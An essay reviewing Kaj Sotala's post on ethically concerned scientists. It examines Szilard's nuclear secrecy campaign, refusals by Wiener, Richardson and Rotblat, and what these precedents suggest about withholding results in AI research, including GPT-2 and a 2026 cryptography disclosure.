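# Kaj Sotala's "A brief history of ethically concerned scientists" and its lessons for AI

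## What the post says and what it asks of researchers

Kaj Sotala posted the essay *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* in February 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). It briefly describes the lives of thirteen scientists and inventors, from Leonardo da Vinci to the programmer Bill Joy, who feared what others might do with their work and acted on that fear. Sotala asks today's researchers, including those in AI, to think about the consequences of their work as these thirteen did, but leaves readers to judge which of them chose well.

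Sotala wrote the essay from research by Vincent Fagot while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation whose stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) calls Sotala a "MIRI researcher" and gives two purposes for the piece: to celebrate scientists who took the social effects of their work seriously, and to make it easier for others to write about the subject. MIRI had taken its name only weeks earlier, having been the Singularity Institute until 30 January. It made the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the institute's conference (MIRI, 2013). MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) describes a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. A group making that shift has to decide how much to publish, which helps to explain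 why some readers took the essay for a defence of secrecy.

### The argument and its cases

Sotala argues that technology grows more dangerous as it grows more powerful, but that the social norms of science formed on the assumption that researchers need not worry much about what others do with their results. The post opens with a line from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1956 that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction. Many scientists did worry about how their results would be used and acted on their concerns. Sotala concludes that more researchers should consider the broader consequences of their work.

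One commenter doubted the opening step, that better weapons lead to more deaths, arguing that the Mongols killed more people with thirteenth-century weapons than died in the First World War, and that the killers in Rwanda mostly used machetes. This is a reasonable doubt about small improvements in weaponry, but it does not address Sotala's main concern, which is how much harm a small group can do. A nuclear bomb or an engineered pathogen lets such a group do more harm, even if the average war gets no bloodier.

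The bigger gap, at the end, is the lack of proof that acting works. The thirteen scientists who acted on their worries prove only that it is possible, and Sotala never claims that they prove more. The source list also gives some reason for caution, since several portraits rely on what the scientists themselves wrote, sometimes decades later.

The responses fall into five groups. Concealment means not publishing a discovery, method or result because of how others might use it. Refusal means declining to share work with, or to work for, a particular user or project, or leaving that project. Some people changed field altogether. Campaigning means trying to change the use of a technology after it exists, through petitions, public argument or new institutions. A moratorium is an agreement among researchers to suspend a defined class of experiments for a time. Several people did more than one of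 these things, so each is grouped below by the response that stands out in Sotala's account.

| Response | Person | Field | Worry | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Leonardo da Vinci | Engineering | Submarines that sink ships with their crews | Withheld the designs |
| Concealment | John Napier | Mathematics | A destructive new form of artillery | Kept the details secret |
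| Concealment | Robert Boyle | Physics, chemistry | Poisons, explosives, counterfeit money | Hid the findings even from close friends |
| Concealment | Leo Szilard | Physics | A German atomic bomb | Had the chain-reaction patent kept secret; later campaigned and changed field |
| Refusal | Joseph Rotblat | Physics | A bomb no longer needed against Germany | Left the Manhattan Project; later campaigned |
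| Refusal | Norbert Wiener | Mathematics, cybernetics | Military use; unemployment through automation | Declined to help the military or General Electric |
| Change of field | Lewis Fry Richardson | Meteorology | Poison gas | Destroyed unpublished work; studied the causes of war |
| Campaigning | Arthur Galston | Botany | Agent Orange, the herbicide sprayed in Vietnam | Pressed the US government to stop the spraying |
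| Campaigning | Bill Joy | Computing | AI, genetic engineering, nanotechnology | Called publicly for limits |
| Moratorium | Paul Berg | Molecular biology | A virus with possible links to cancer, spliced into gut bacteria | Halted the experiment; called for a pause |
| Moratorium | Robert Pollack | Biology | The same experiment | Helped to persuade Berg to halt |
| Moratorium | Maxine Singer | Molecular biology | Hazards of recombinant DNA | Co-wrote a letter of warning; helped to organise the Asilomar conference |
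| None of the five | Clara Immerwahr | Chemistry | Poison gas | Tried to dissuade her husband, Fritz Haber; killed herself after he oversaw its use |

The list is not encouraging, and a commenter pointed out that the recombinant DNA experiment was the only thing on it that anyone had stopped in advance. Others replied that successes tend to go unrecorded, a form of survivorship bias. Nobody can tell how long Napier's silence delayed advances in artillery, and a scientist who kept a discovery completely secret would never appear in a post like Sotala's. The point is sound, but it isn't evidence that concealment works, because the record would look the same whether there were many hidden successes or none.

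### The part about computing

The post gives AI little space. Its closing section, on "informatics", takes up about a fifth of the essay and covers two people. One of them, Wiener, appears earlier as an opponent of military research. When MIRI advertised the post to its supporters, it highlighted Napier, Richardson, Szilard and Rotblat, none of whom worked on computers.

Sotala introduces the subject by predicting that AI systems may turn out to be the extreme case of a technology that looks harmless at first and later becomes able to do great damage. They could cause human extinction, in Sotala's view, if they became capable of rapid self-improvement. Sotala gives no argument for this in the essay and turns next to Wiener, who published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science* in 1960.

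Wiener warned that machines may act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. He also warned that machines, like the genies of folk tales, may carry out a wish literally and ignore its intent. An operator who had set the wrong goal could notice and correct it if the machine were slow, and speed would do no harm if the goal were perfectly specified. But when a machine is fast and its goal is wrong, the operator has no chance to correct it, so the goal has to be right beforehand. Wiener wrote that the goal given to the machine has to be "the purpose which we really desire" and not an imitation of it.

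Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, traces Wiener's warnings about computers back to 1948, eight years before the Dartmouth conference gave artificial intelligence its name. In *Cybernetics*, published that year, Wiener wrote that the new machines had "unheard-of importance for good and for evil". Two years later Wiener warned that a group of people might use such machines to tighten its control over everybody else. The 1960 paper adds the danger that a machine might go wrong even though its owners mean well.

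Joy co-founded Sun Microsystems and played a major part in developing the BSD version of the Unix operating system. In 1998 Joy happened to meet the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference where both were speaking, and Kurzweil handed over a preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. That book and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec left Joy wondering whether a career in computing had helped to prepare a world in which machines replace people. This led Joy to write "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in 2000. In it, Joy called for limits on technologies too dangerous to develop, naming AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy also doubted that people who had downloaded themselves into machines would still be human in any sense we would recognise, a concern separate from accidents or attacks.

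Joy's follow-up was modest. In 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote a newspaper article against the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. He also started a book on dangerous technologies, but decided that investment would achieve more and joined a venture capital firm to back green technology. Sotala's essay has no example of anyone who withheld a result in AI or agreed with colleagues to pause work on it. Its nearest case is Wiener, who refused to teach automation to General Electric's engineers because he worried about jobs. Anyone who wants guidance for AI from these precedents has to extrapolate from physics, chemistry and biology.

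### The quarrel over secrecy

The original version of the essay opened by saying that the general attitude of the day was that scientists should share all research as widely as possible and bear no responsibility for its use. Several readers concluded that Sotala opposed sharing. The sharpest of them, posting as V_V, replied that public discussion of a dangerous discovery is better than leaving it to companies and governments, that secrets leak, and that others would soon find the same thing (the rediscovery argument). V_V also suspected that Sotala's employer used talk of dangerous knowledge to excuse how little it had published. Another commenter argued that secrecy can itself kill people. If chemists had kept quiet about the toxicity of dimethylmercury, laboratories would still be learning of it only after staff were poisoned.

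Sotala called it a common misunderstanding that the post advocates secrecy. He removed the mention of hiding one's work from the opening paragraph and added a paragraph to clarify that the post does not argue for any specific approach. The table supports Sotala, since only four of its thirteen entries involve concealment. But the critics had a point about balance, because the essay includes no case in which silence did harm. Readers also corrected the account of Berg's experiment and pointed out that Szilard's patent was for the chain reaction, not the atomic bomb.

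Sotala also applied the essay to AI in a reply to V_V, saying that its message for the field was "consider the consequences of your work and do what you feel is best". That could mean secrecy, but it could equally mean choosing the kinds of AI design that seem safest, looking for reasonable regulation, or telling other scientists about risks uncovered in one's own research. Whether to publish remained an open question. The reply clearly answers the charge of promoting secrecy, but it doesn't give much help to a researcher with a decision to make, since Napier and Galston both did what they felt was best and did opposite things.

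### Whether scientists answer for uses

V_V also objected to the premise, asking, "Seriously, who is claiming that scientists should not take ethics into consideration?" Hardly anyone denies that scientists should behave ethically while they work, for instance towards experimental subjects. But Sotala's premise concerns what other people later do with the results, and plenty of scientists have disclaimed responsibility for that.

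The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that science must accept no handicaps. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, calls the usual form of this view a "scientific firewall", in which scientists may investigate anything and blame for the applications falls on engineers and politicians. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* reports that many people who faced a dual-use problem have denied any duty even to deliberate about it. Some researchers still hold this view. In discussions reported in *I am Primarily Paid for Publishing…*, a senior life scientist said that consequences are so hard to anticipate that "we have no reason to think about this", though a younger researcher objected that "you cannot just wash your hands". Many of the academics interviewed for *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia* thought that safety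 concerns should not constrain research too much. These examples do not show how common the attitude is.

Official norms had moved the other way well before 2013. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies, declared that scientists should always consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their activities. Academies from more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. Computing had a code of conduct as early as 1966, though Müller finds that some practitioners still think ethics is unnecessary because technology is neutral and their intentions are good. Sotala's "general attitude" therefore fairly describes what many scientists say, but it doesn't match what their academies had put in writing.

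The philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) gives a reason for scientists to answer for other people's choices. In *The moral responsibilities of scientists*, she separates the duties that come with being a scientist from the duties everyone has, and argues that being a scientist doesn't exempt anyone from the general ones. Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?* puts the same position in everyday terms. Giving no thought to plausible side effects is negligent, and seeing them and doing nothing is reckless. Even on a worthwhile trip, a driver who never looks in the mirror is negligent, and one who sees a cyclist and turns anyway is reckless.

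The word "plausible" matters because the best defence of the firewall is that scientists cannot foresee how their results will be used. The National Academies' *Appendix M Extract from Report On Being a Scientist* concedes that the consequences of basic research are "virtually impossible to foresee", but also says that scientists have responsibilities to society. Whether a scientist can foresee a harm depends largely on how close the result is to it. Koepsell describes an Australian team that inserted a mouse gene into the mousepox virus and got a strain that killed vaccinated mice. The step from there to smallpox was obvious to military researchers in the United States. This is dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Scientists often cite the beneficial uses when they disclaim the harmful ones, but if they can foresee both, they cannot claim ignorance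 of the harm.

The duty requires less than critics tend to fear. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* offers two ways to meet it. A scientist can estimate the likely uses of the research and decide, partly on that basis, whether to continue. Or the scientist can try to escape the dilemma, for example by developing a safeguard that prevents the misuse but preserves the benefits. Both options are more definite than doing what one feels is best, and they don't presume that the scientist should stop.

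The remaining objection is that scientists do not choose their work. A commenter argued that funding bodies decide what scientists study, and that resigning would change neither the topics nor the outcome, since other candidates would take the job. Another replied that nobody has to take a job just because they trained for it. That is true, but people need an income, and they surely bear less responsibility when they have less real choice. Still, funders rarely control everything. *The past and future of RRI* retells an early case from *Nova Scientia*, by the sixteenth-century mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia. Tartaglia worked out how a cannon's angle affects where the shot lands, burned the papers after deciding that perfecting such an art was wrong, and then published after all when Turkish armies threatened Vienna and northern Italy. Both decisions were Tartaglia's own. Scientists also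 tend to claim the freedom to pick their own questions, and those who do can hardly say that someone else made the choice. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, reports that recent statements tie that freedom to social responsibility.

The claim that resigning changes nothing is harder to dismiss, because it is about effects, which no theory of responsibility can settle. A scientist may be right to refuse and still make no difference. The effect depends on how many other people could do the same work and whether they choose to do it.

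## Keeping discoveries secret: Szilard and the nuclear chain reaction

Concealment works only until somebody else makes the same discovery or gives it away. For the three earliest people in *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists*, nobody knows how long that took. Leonardo wrote that he would not "publish nor divulge" his submarine because of "the evil nature of men", which is good evidence of his motive but not of what his secrecy achieved. Boyle also left a statement in his own words, but we can't use it to check whether the poisons and explosives he hid would have worked. The evidence for Napier is the weakest, because Sotala reports a destructive trial of his new artillery and a deathbed speech against new weapons but quotes nothing he said or wrote.

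Judging from the post, none of the three had to persuade anyone else to keep quiet. The physicist Leo Szilard did, and letters and interviews record how the people he approached responded.

### The patent

Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, was living in London in 1933 when he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the number of splitting atoms would double at every step. A large enough mass of the right element would release enormous energy. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, *The World Set Free*, and saw the military use at once. But he didn't know of any element that behaved this way.

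Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), he later learned that it could stay secret only if he assigned it to a government office, and he gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936. Sotala attributes this to Szilard's fear that Nazi scientists would find the patent. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives a different explanation in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. He says that secret patents were unusual, and that filing one guaranteed that military and technical people would examine the idea closely. He thinks Szilard hoped they would pay for experiments and never expected a patent to stop the Germans.

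Szilard later wrote that he "did not want this patent to become public". The two motives are compatible, since he could have wanted British officials, but not German ones, to read the document. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts for MIRI in 2015, leaves the motive open and finds that the patent achieved neither aim, according to MIRI's *New report*. Although the document stayed secret, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of the idea independently in 1934, and the British authorities showed no interest in funding the work.

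In 1935 Szilard went further and suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes a cool response. The leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected him of patenting for money and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

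### The campaign of 1939

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, and published almost immediately despite misgivings about the Nazi regime. Szilard now had a candidate element for a chain reaction, but he did not yet know whether each fission released more than one new neutron on average.

Szilard had moved to New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

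On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In an oddly tentative letter, he said that a cable might follow if physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, describing his work on fission without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

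The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to withhold it. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers. When news of the French article arrived, Fermi felt there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the important figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought the French would have to agree to secrecy, because otherwise the Americans would see French results without sharing their own.

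Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a better plan, which dealt with the worry about credit. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr agreed to help although he doubted that it would work.

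Joliot-Curie refused, and Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of science, and his group feared losing both priority and funding for work on nuclear power. They doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany, or that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. They also thought an atomic bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had then considered, one that needed tons of natural uranium.

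On 22 April the French published their figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed immediately. Grace concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The timing fits, but Germany had its own nuclear physicists and had known about fission for longer than anyone. The article probably brought the German project forward, but Germany would likely have started one without it.

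### Graphite, plutonium and the loss of control

Szilard had more success the following year. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down, because slow neutrons are more likely to split further atoms. In spring 1940 Fermi's group found that graphite was suitable, and Szilard talked Fermi out of publishing the result. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and turned instead to heavy water, which came mainly from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

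Ord thinks that Fermi's silence "probably forced" the Germans to rely on heavy water. This is the best argument for Szilard's campaign, but it is uncertain. Soviet physicists published a correct measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed, though they might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize. The German programme was also short of exceptional scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven abroad, so it might have failed even with graphite. According to MIRI's summary, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference.

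In May 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on how to turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could release explosive energy. Szilard saw that chemists could separate this element from uranium, avoiding the enormous expense of separating one form of uranium from another. He asked Turner to delay publication, and Turner agreed. German physicists had the same idea by July. Soviet physicists got it only in 1943, from spies. Turner's silence may not explain this three-year delay, because in 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and the Soviets overlooked the article until their spies had told them about plutonium.

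Szilard is also famous for a disclosure, the August 1939 letter in which he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. They feared that Germany would build one first, a form of the race argument. Sotala writes that the letter was instrumental in starting the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, but Wellerstein told Grace that it probably changed little. Roosevelt authorised a modest committee, which by 1941 had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. The real push came from a British report that persuaded the science administrator Vannevar Bush. Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the government involved at all, but Ord's spending figures support Wellerstein. The government spent about $15 million in the three years after the letter and more than $1.8 billion in the three after that.

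Wellerstein regards the censorship campaign as Szilard's most important contribution, because it led to lasting institutions. Fermi later said that physicists, not generals, had started nuclear secrecy, and that Szilard was mostly responsible (quoted in Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). At first individual scientists kept quiet about their results. Then journals screened papers, the civilian government imposed secrecy, and by 1943 the military was enforcing it. The physicists had expected the secrecy to be temporary.

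The scientists had also lost their say over how their work would be used. Bush told them not to discuss policy. On 17 July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first explaining the surrender terms to Japan in full and giving it a chance to accept them. The petition went through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, took action against Szilard and fired many of the signatories. Szilard could not appeal to the public because the subject was secret.

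### Why one refusal is enough

The 1939 plan failed although most of the people Szilard's friends approached agreed to it. This is unsurprising. If five groups can each publish a result, and each independently keeps silent with probability 0.9, the probability that all five keep silent is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With ten groups it falls to about 0.35. For a 90 per cent chance of silence from five groups, each would need to be about 98 per cent reliable.

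Real groups influence one another's decisions. Fermi wanted to publish as soon as the French had, and reactions like his make secrecy more likely to collapse once one group publishes. But groups that trust one another can agree to stay silent, and the journals could have held back papers from many groups at once.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in 2016, which they called the "unilateralist's curse". Several well-intentioned people each estimate whether publishing would do more good than harm. Their estimates differ, and any of them can publish alone, so the most optimistic person decides, even if the rest are right to be worried. If each of five groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful result to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will publish it.

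They propose pooling the estimates and taking the median, or simply voting. In the same example, a majority would choose to publish only if at least three of the five groups were wrong, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent. Ord points out that Fermi did this when he accepted the majority view in New York. But Joliot-Curie had no part in that vote and no reason to feel bound by it. He also stood to lose priority and funding, a conflict of interest that pooling estimates would not remove.

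### Would someone else have found it?

V_V argues that others would soon rediscover whatever a scientist conceals. This claim is partly about timing, and the atomic programmes offer a way to test it because several countries were working separately on the same problems. The table draws on Ord's account.

| Idea or result | First found by | Found by others |
|---|---|---|
| A neutron chain reaction is possible | Szilard, 1933 | Landau, 1934; Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer, early 1939 |
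| Plutonium could fuel a bomb | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940; Britain, early 1941; Soviet Union only through spies, 1943 |
| A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons | Britain, February 1940 | Soviet Union; the United States learned it from Britain; Germany apparently never |
| Graphite works in a reactor | United States and Soviet Union, 1940 | Britain learned it from the United States; Germany never |

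The chain reaction is the best support for the rediscovery argument. Two people saw the possibility in the six years before anyone knew of fission, and three more saw it independently within about a week of the news. Fission had made the idea obvious, so a physicist who could have hoped to keep it quiet for years in 1934 could hope for only days in February 1939.

Graphite is an awkward case for V_V's argument. The measurement was not especially hard, but once the Germans had a wrong answer, they had no reason to try again. Similarly, Fermi's team first split uranium in 1934 but thought they had made new elements, and physicists took four more years to realise what was happening. So a result can stay hidden for a long time, even when many people work in the field, if those looking for it believe they already have the answer.

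One commenter on Sotala's post replied that even a delay of a few years can matter in the middle of a major war. The atomic bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission and was ready only about a month before Japan surrendered, so a year's delay would have kept it out of the war. That might not have been better. The same commenter suggested that without the example of Hiroshima, the superpowers might have been more willing to use such weapons on each other in the 1950s.

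Survivorship bias does not hide every success, although another commenter said that no history of successful concealment can exist. A secret that had to last only a few years can later appear in the record as a success. Historians know about Fermi's graphite result and Turner's paper because the reasons for hiding them eventually lapsed and the physicists kept their letters.

A third commenter proposed that scientists publish a discovery if the expected harm is low. If the expected harm is high, they should conceal the discovery when few people work in the field, but reveal at least part of it when many do, because others will reach it anyway and discussion may help. By this rule, Szilard was right to be secretive in 1934 but should have become more open in 1939. V_V asked how often anyone makes a dangerous breakthrough in a field that few people care about. Szilard did, but such cases are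 surely rare.

The rule is a sensible start, but the size of a field doesn't reliably predict how soon someone will repeat a particular result. Nuclear physics was crowded in 1940, yet withholding results may have done the most good then. The rule also ignores whether publication helps people protect themselves. Chemists can avoid dimethylmercury once they know it is toxic, but published neutron research would not have helped a city defend itself against an atomic bomb.

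### Withholding results in AI

OpenAI tried a mild form of concealment in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, but two Brown University graduates had released their own replica in August. OpenAI had also held back the training data and code, but its public description of the method was enough for others with the computing power to build a similar model. GPT-2 was so weak by today's standards that we can learn little from it about keeping something really dangerous secret.

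A more serious test came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

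Disclosure does help the defenders here, because they can switch to newer "post-quantum" standards that do not share the weaknesses. But switching takes time, and both companies expect to finish their own move only in the first half of 2027, so they published the warning and withheld the method. In July the company had published two other attacks, neither of which affected any system in use, as described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Deciding by who would be exposed and for how long is a better rule than deciding by the size of the field.

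The companies also make a version of the rediscovery argument. They say that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is consistent with hiding their own methods if the secret has to last only until the switch is complete. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it will last that long. Two laboratories found such weaknesses separately "in recent months", which suggests that a third could. The time between the two discoveries would be the best clue to how soon, but the companies are withholding the dates.

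Partial secrecy causes problems of its own. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of detail led people online to fear that major encryption systems had already failed. Rumours had started before the announcement, and Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that many of them came from misreading a computer scientist's prediction. Rivals also learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Ord counts the fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important atomic secrets, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima revealed this. Silence can also reveal a secret, as when Soviet scientists guessed that America was building a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had vanished from the journals.

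Ord's main worry about AI more generally is spying. The Manhattan Project hid its laboratory in a desert, but Soviet spies still obtained thousands of pages of documents. Ord estimates that even with equally tight security, an AI developer's key ideas would leak within two months to two years. A developer therefore cannot count on building powerful AI first and using its lead to make the system safe afterwards. Safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work. Ord concedes that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and that they had many communist sympathisers to recruit, but suggests that a belief in openness could lead AI researchers to leak too.

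Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds disagreement about secrecy. Hatz describes Grace as finding that secrecy had limited or ambiguous success, and Ord as more sceptical. Ord is more sceptical about keeping secrets from spies, but is more favourable than Grace about physicists choosing to withhold their own papers. The distinction matters for AI because a company may be able to keep one finding quiet for six months but not to protect its whole research programme for years. Hatz also reports an argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust they need to cooperate with each other. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that secrecy may make AI systems more opaque and so more dangerous.

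Governments could try to keep AI research secret by classifying it, as the United States did with nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher think this could be sound policy but expect American courts to presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Until the government can show this, secrecy in American AI research will depend mostly on whether each laboratory agrees to it, as it did among physicists in 1939.

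## Refusing, leaving and campaigning: Wiener, Rotblat, Richardson and Galston

A scientist can refuse to take part in something without anyone else's consent, so refusal is much easier to arrange than the pact of silence that Szilard's friends attempted in 1939. But it changes little unless the scientist is hard to replace or others hear of the refusal and act differently.

### Wiener's open letter

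After the bombing of Hiroshima, a researcher at a large aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written during the war. Wiener refused and sent his reply to the *Atlantic Monthly*, which printed it in January 1947. He wrote that the government's own conduct had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act", and that he would no longer give such information to people who might use it to bomb the defenceless.

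*A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* quotes Wiener conceding that anyone could obtain the paper with enough effort, so his protest to the aircraft company could only be "pro forma". He was glad that the paper was out of print because the request for it let him raise the issue in public. In 1949 he published his wartime work on prediction as a book, which the company could buy.

That same year General Electric asked him to advise its managers and train its engineers in automation. He refused, and wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, to warn him of the coming job losses. Reuther was interested and the two men met, but automation went ahead.

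Wiener had a permanent post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and could afford to do without consulting fees. Einstein praised the letter and said international security would benefit if all prominent American scientists took the same attitude. Most did not, and the military funded a growing share of American research in the years that followed.

### Richardson and the gas experts

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker who drove ambulances in France during the First World War while working out how to forecast the weather by calculation. He rejoined Britain's Meteorological Office in 1919 and resigned in 1920, when the Air Ministry took it over, because he would not work for a body tied to the armed forces. Sotala puts this about twenty years too late, writing that the military tried to recruit Richardson for work on poison gas during the Second World War and that he then abandoned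 meteorology.

Richardson kept studying turbulence in his own time while teaching at a college. His wife Dorothy later recalled that the people most interested in this research were the poison-gas experts, and that he stopped the work and destroyed whatever he had not published. By the late 1920s he had turned to psychology, and from the mid-1930s he worked mainly on the causes of war.

For Richardson, the first decision meant giving up his job, and the second meant giving up a field he had helped to create, since modern forecasting descends from his method. His decisions had no clear effect on gas warfare. His published papers on how particles spread through the air were still available in libraries, and Graham Sutton, a meteorologist at Britain's chemical warfare station at Porton Down, published a theory of the same process in 1932.

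The effect on the study of war was much larger. Richardson counted wars and sorted them by the number of dead, and he described an arms race with a pair of equations. If x and y are the armaments of two countries, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, a and b measure how much the expense holds it back, and g and h represent its standing grievances. If ab is greater than kl, armaments settle at a steady level. If kl is greater, the reactions outweigh the restraint from expense and the race accelerates. Conflict researchers still teach the model, though nobody can point to a war it prevented. Richardson's two main books on the subject came out in 1960, seven years after his death.

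Sotala's essay also includes Clara Immerwahr, who took her own life in May 1915, days after her husband, Fritz Haber, oversaw the first large chlorine attack. Historians disagree about how far her opposition to his work explains her death, because no farewell letter survives and much of the testimony dates from decades later.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, went to Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, in early 1944. He believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he describes a dinner that March at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their project, Rotblat asked to leave.

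The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented conversations, because they had given dates for them. He still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, and the agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box containing all his papers vanished from the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

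Groves's remark rests on Rotblat's memory, and Rotblat's accounts of it differ. In 1985 he wrote, "Whatever his exact words, his real meaning was clear." But *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) quotes another account in which Rotblat gives the exact words and says he remembers them "to this day". Groves certainly held that opinion. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. But when an interviewer raised this in 1963, he talked about keeping secrets from a future enemy and described his mission as ending the war sooner. The remark is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence of why the government was building the bomb.

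Rotblat also simplified the rest of the story. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the "moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". James Chadwick, who led the British team, saw clear advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where he could revive the department and collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home. Rotblat did both, then helped plan a new accelerator. According to Brown, he decided to leave academic nuclear physics only after Hiroshima, and he became a full-time medical physicist in 1950.

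Chadwick told Rotblat that he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never get in if he took the hospital post. He took it, and the society did not elect him until he was 86.

Rotblat's public influence began after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive dust. A Japanese scientist gave him an analysis of the dust, and Rotblat worked out from it that most of the explosive energy had come from fission and that the weapon was far dirtier than he had told BBC viewers. He made this public despite official opposition. By then he was working with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and in 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

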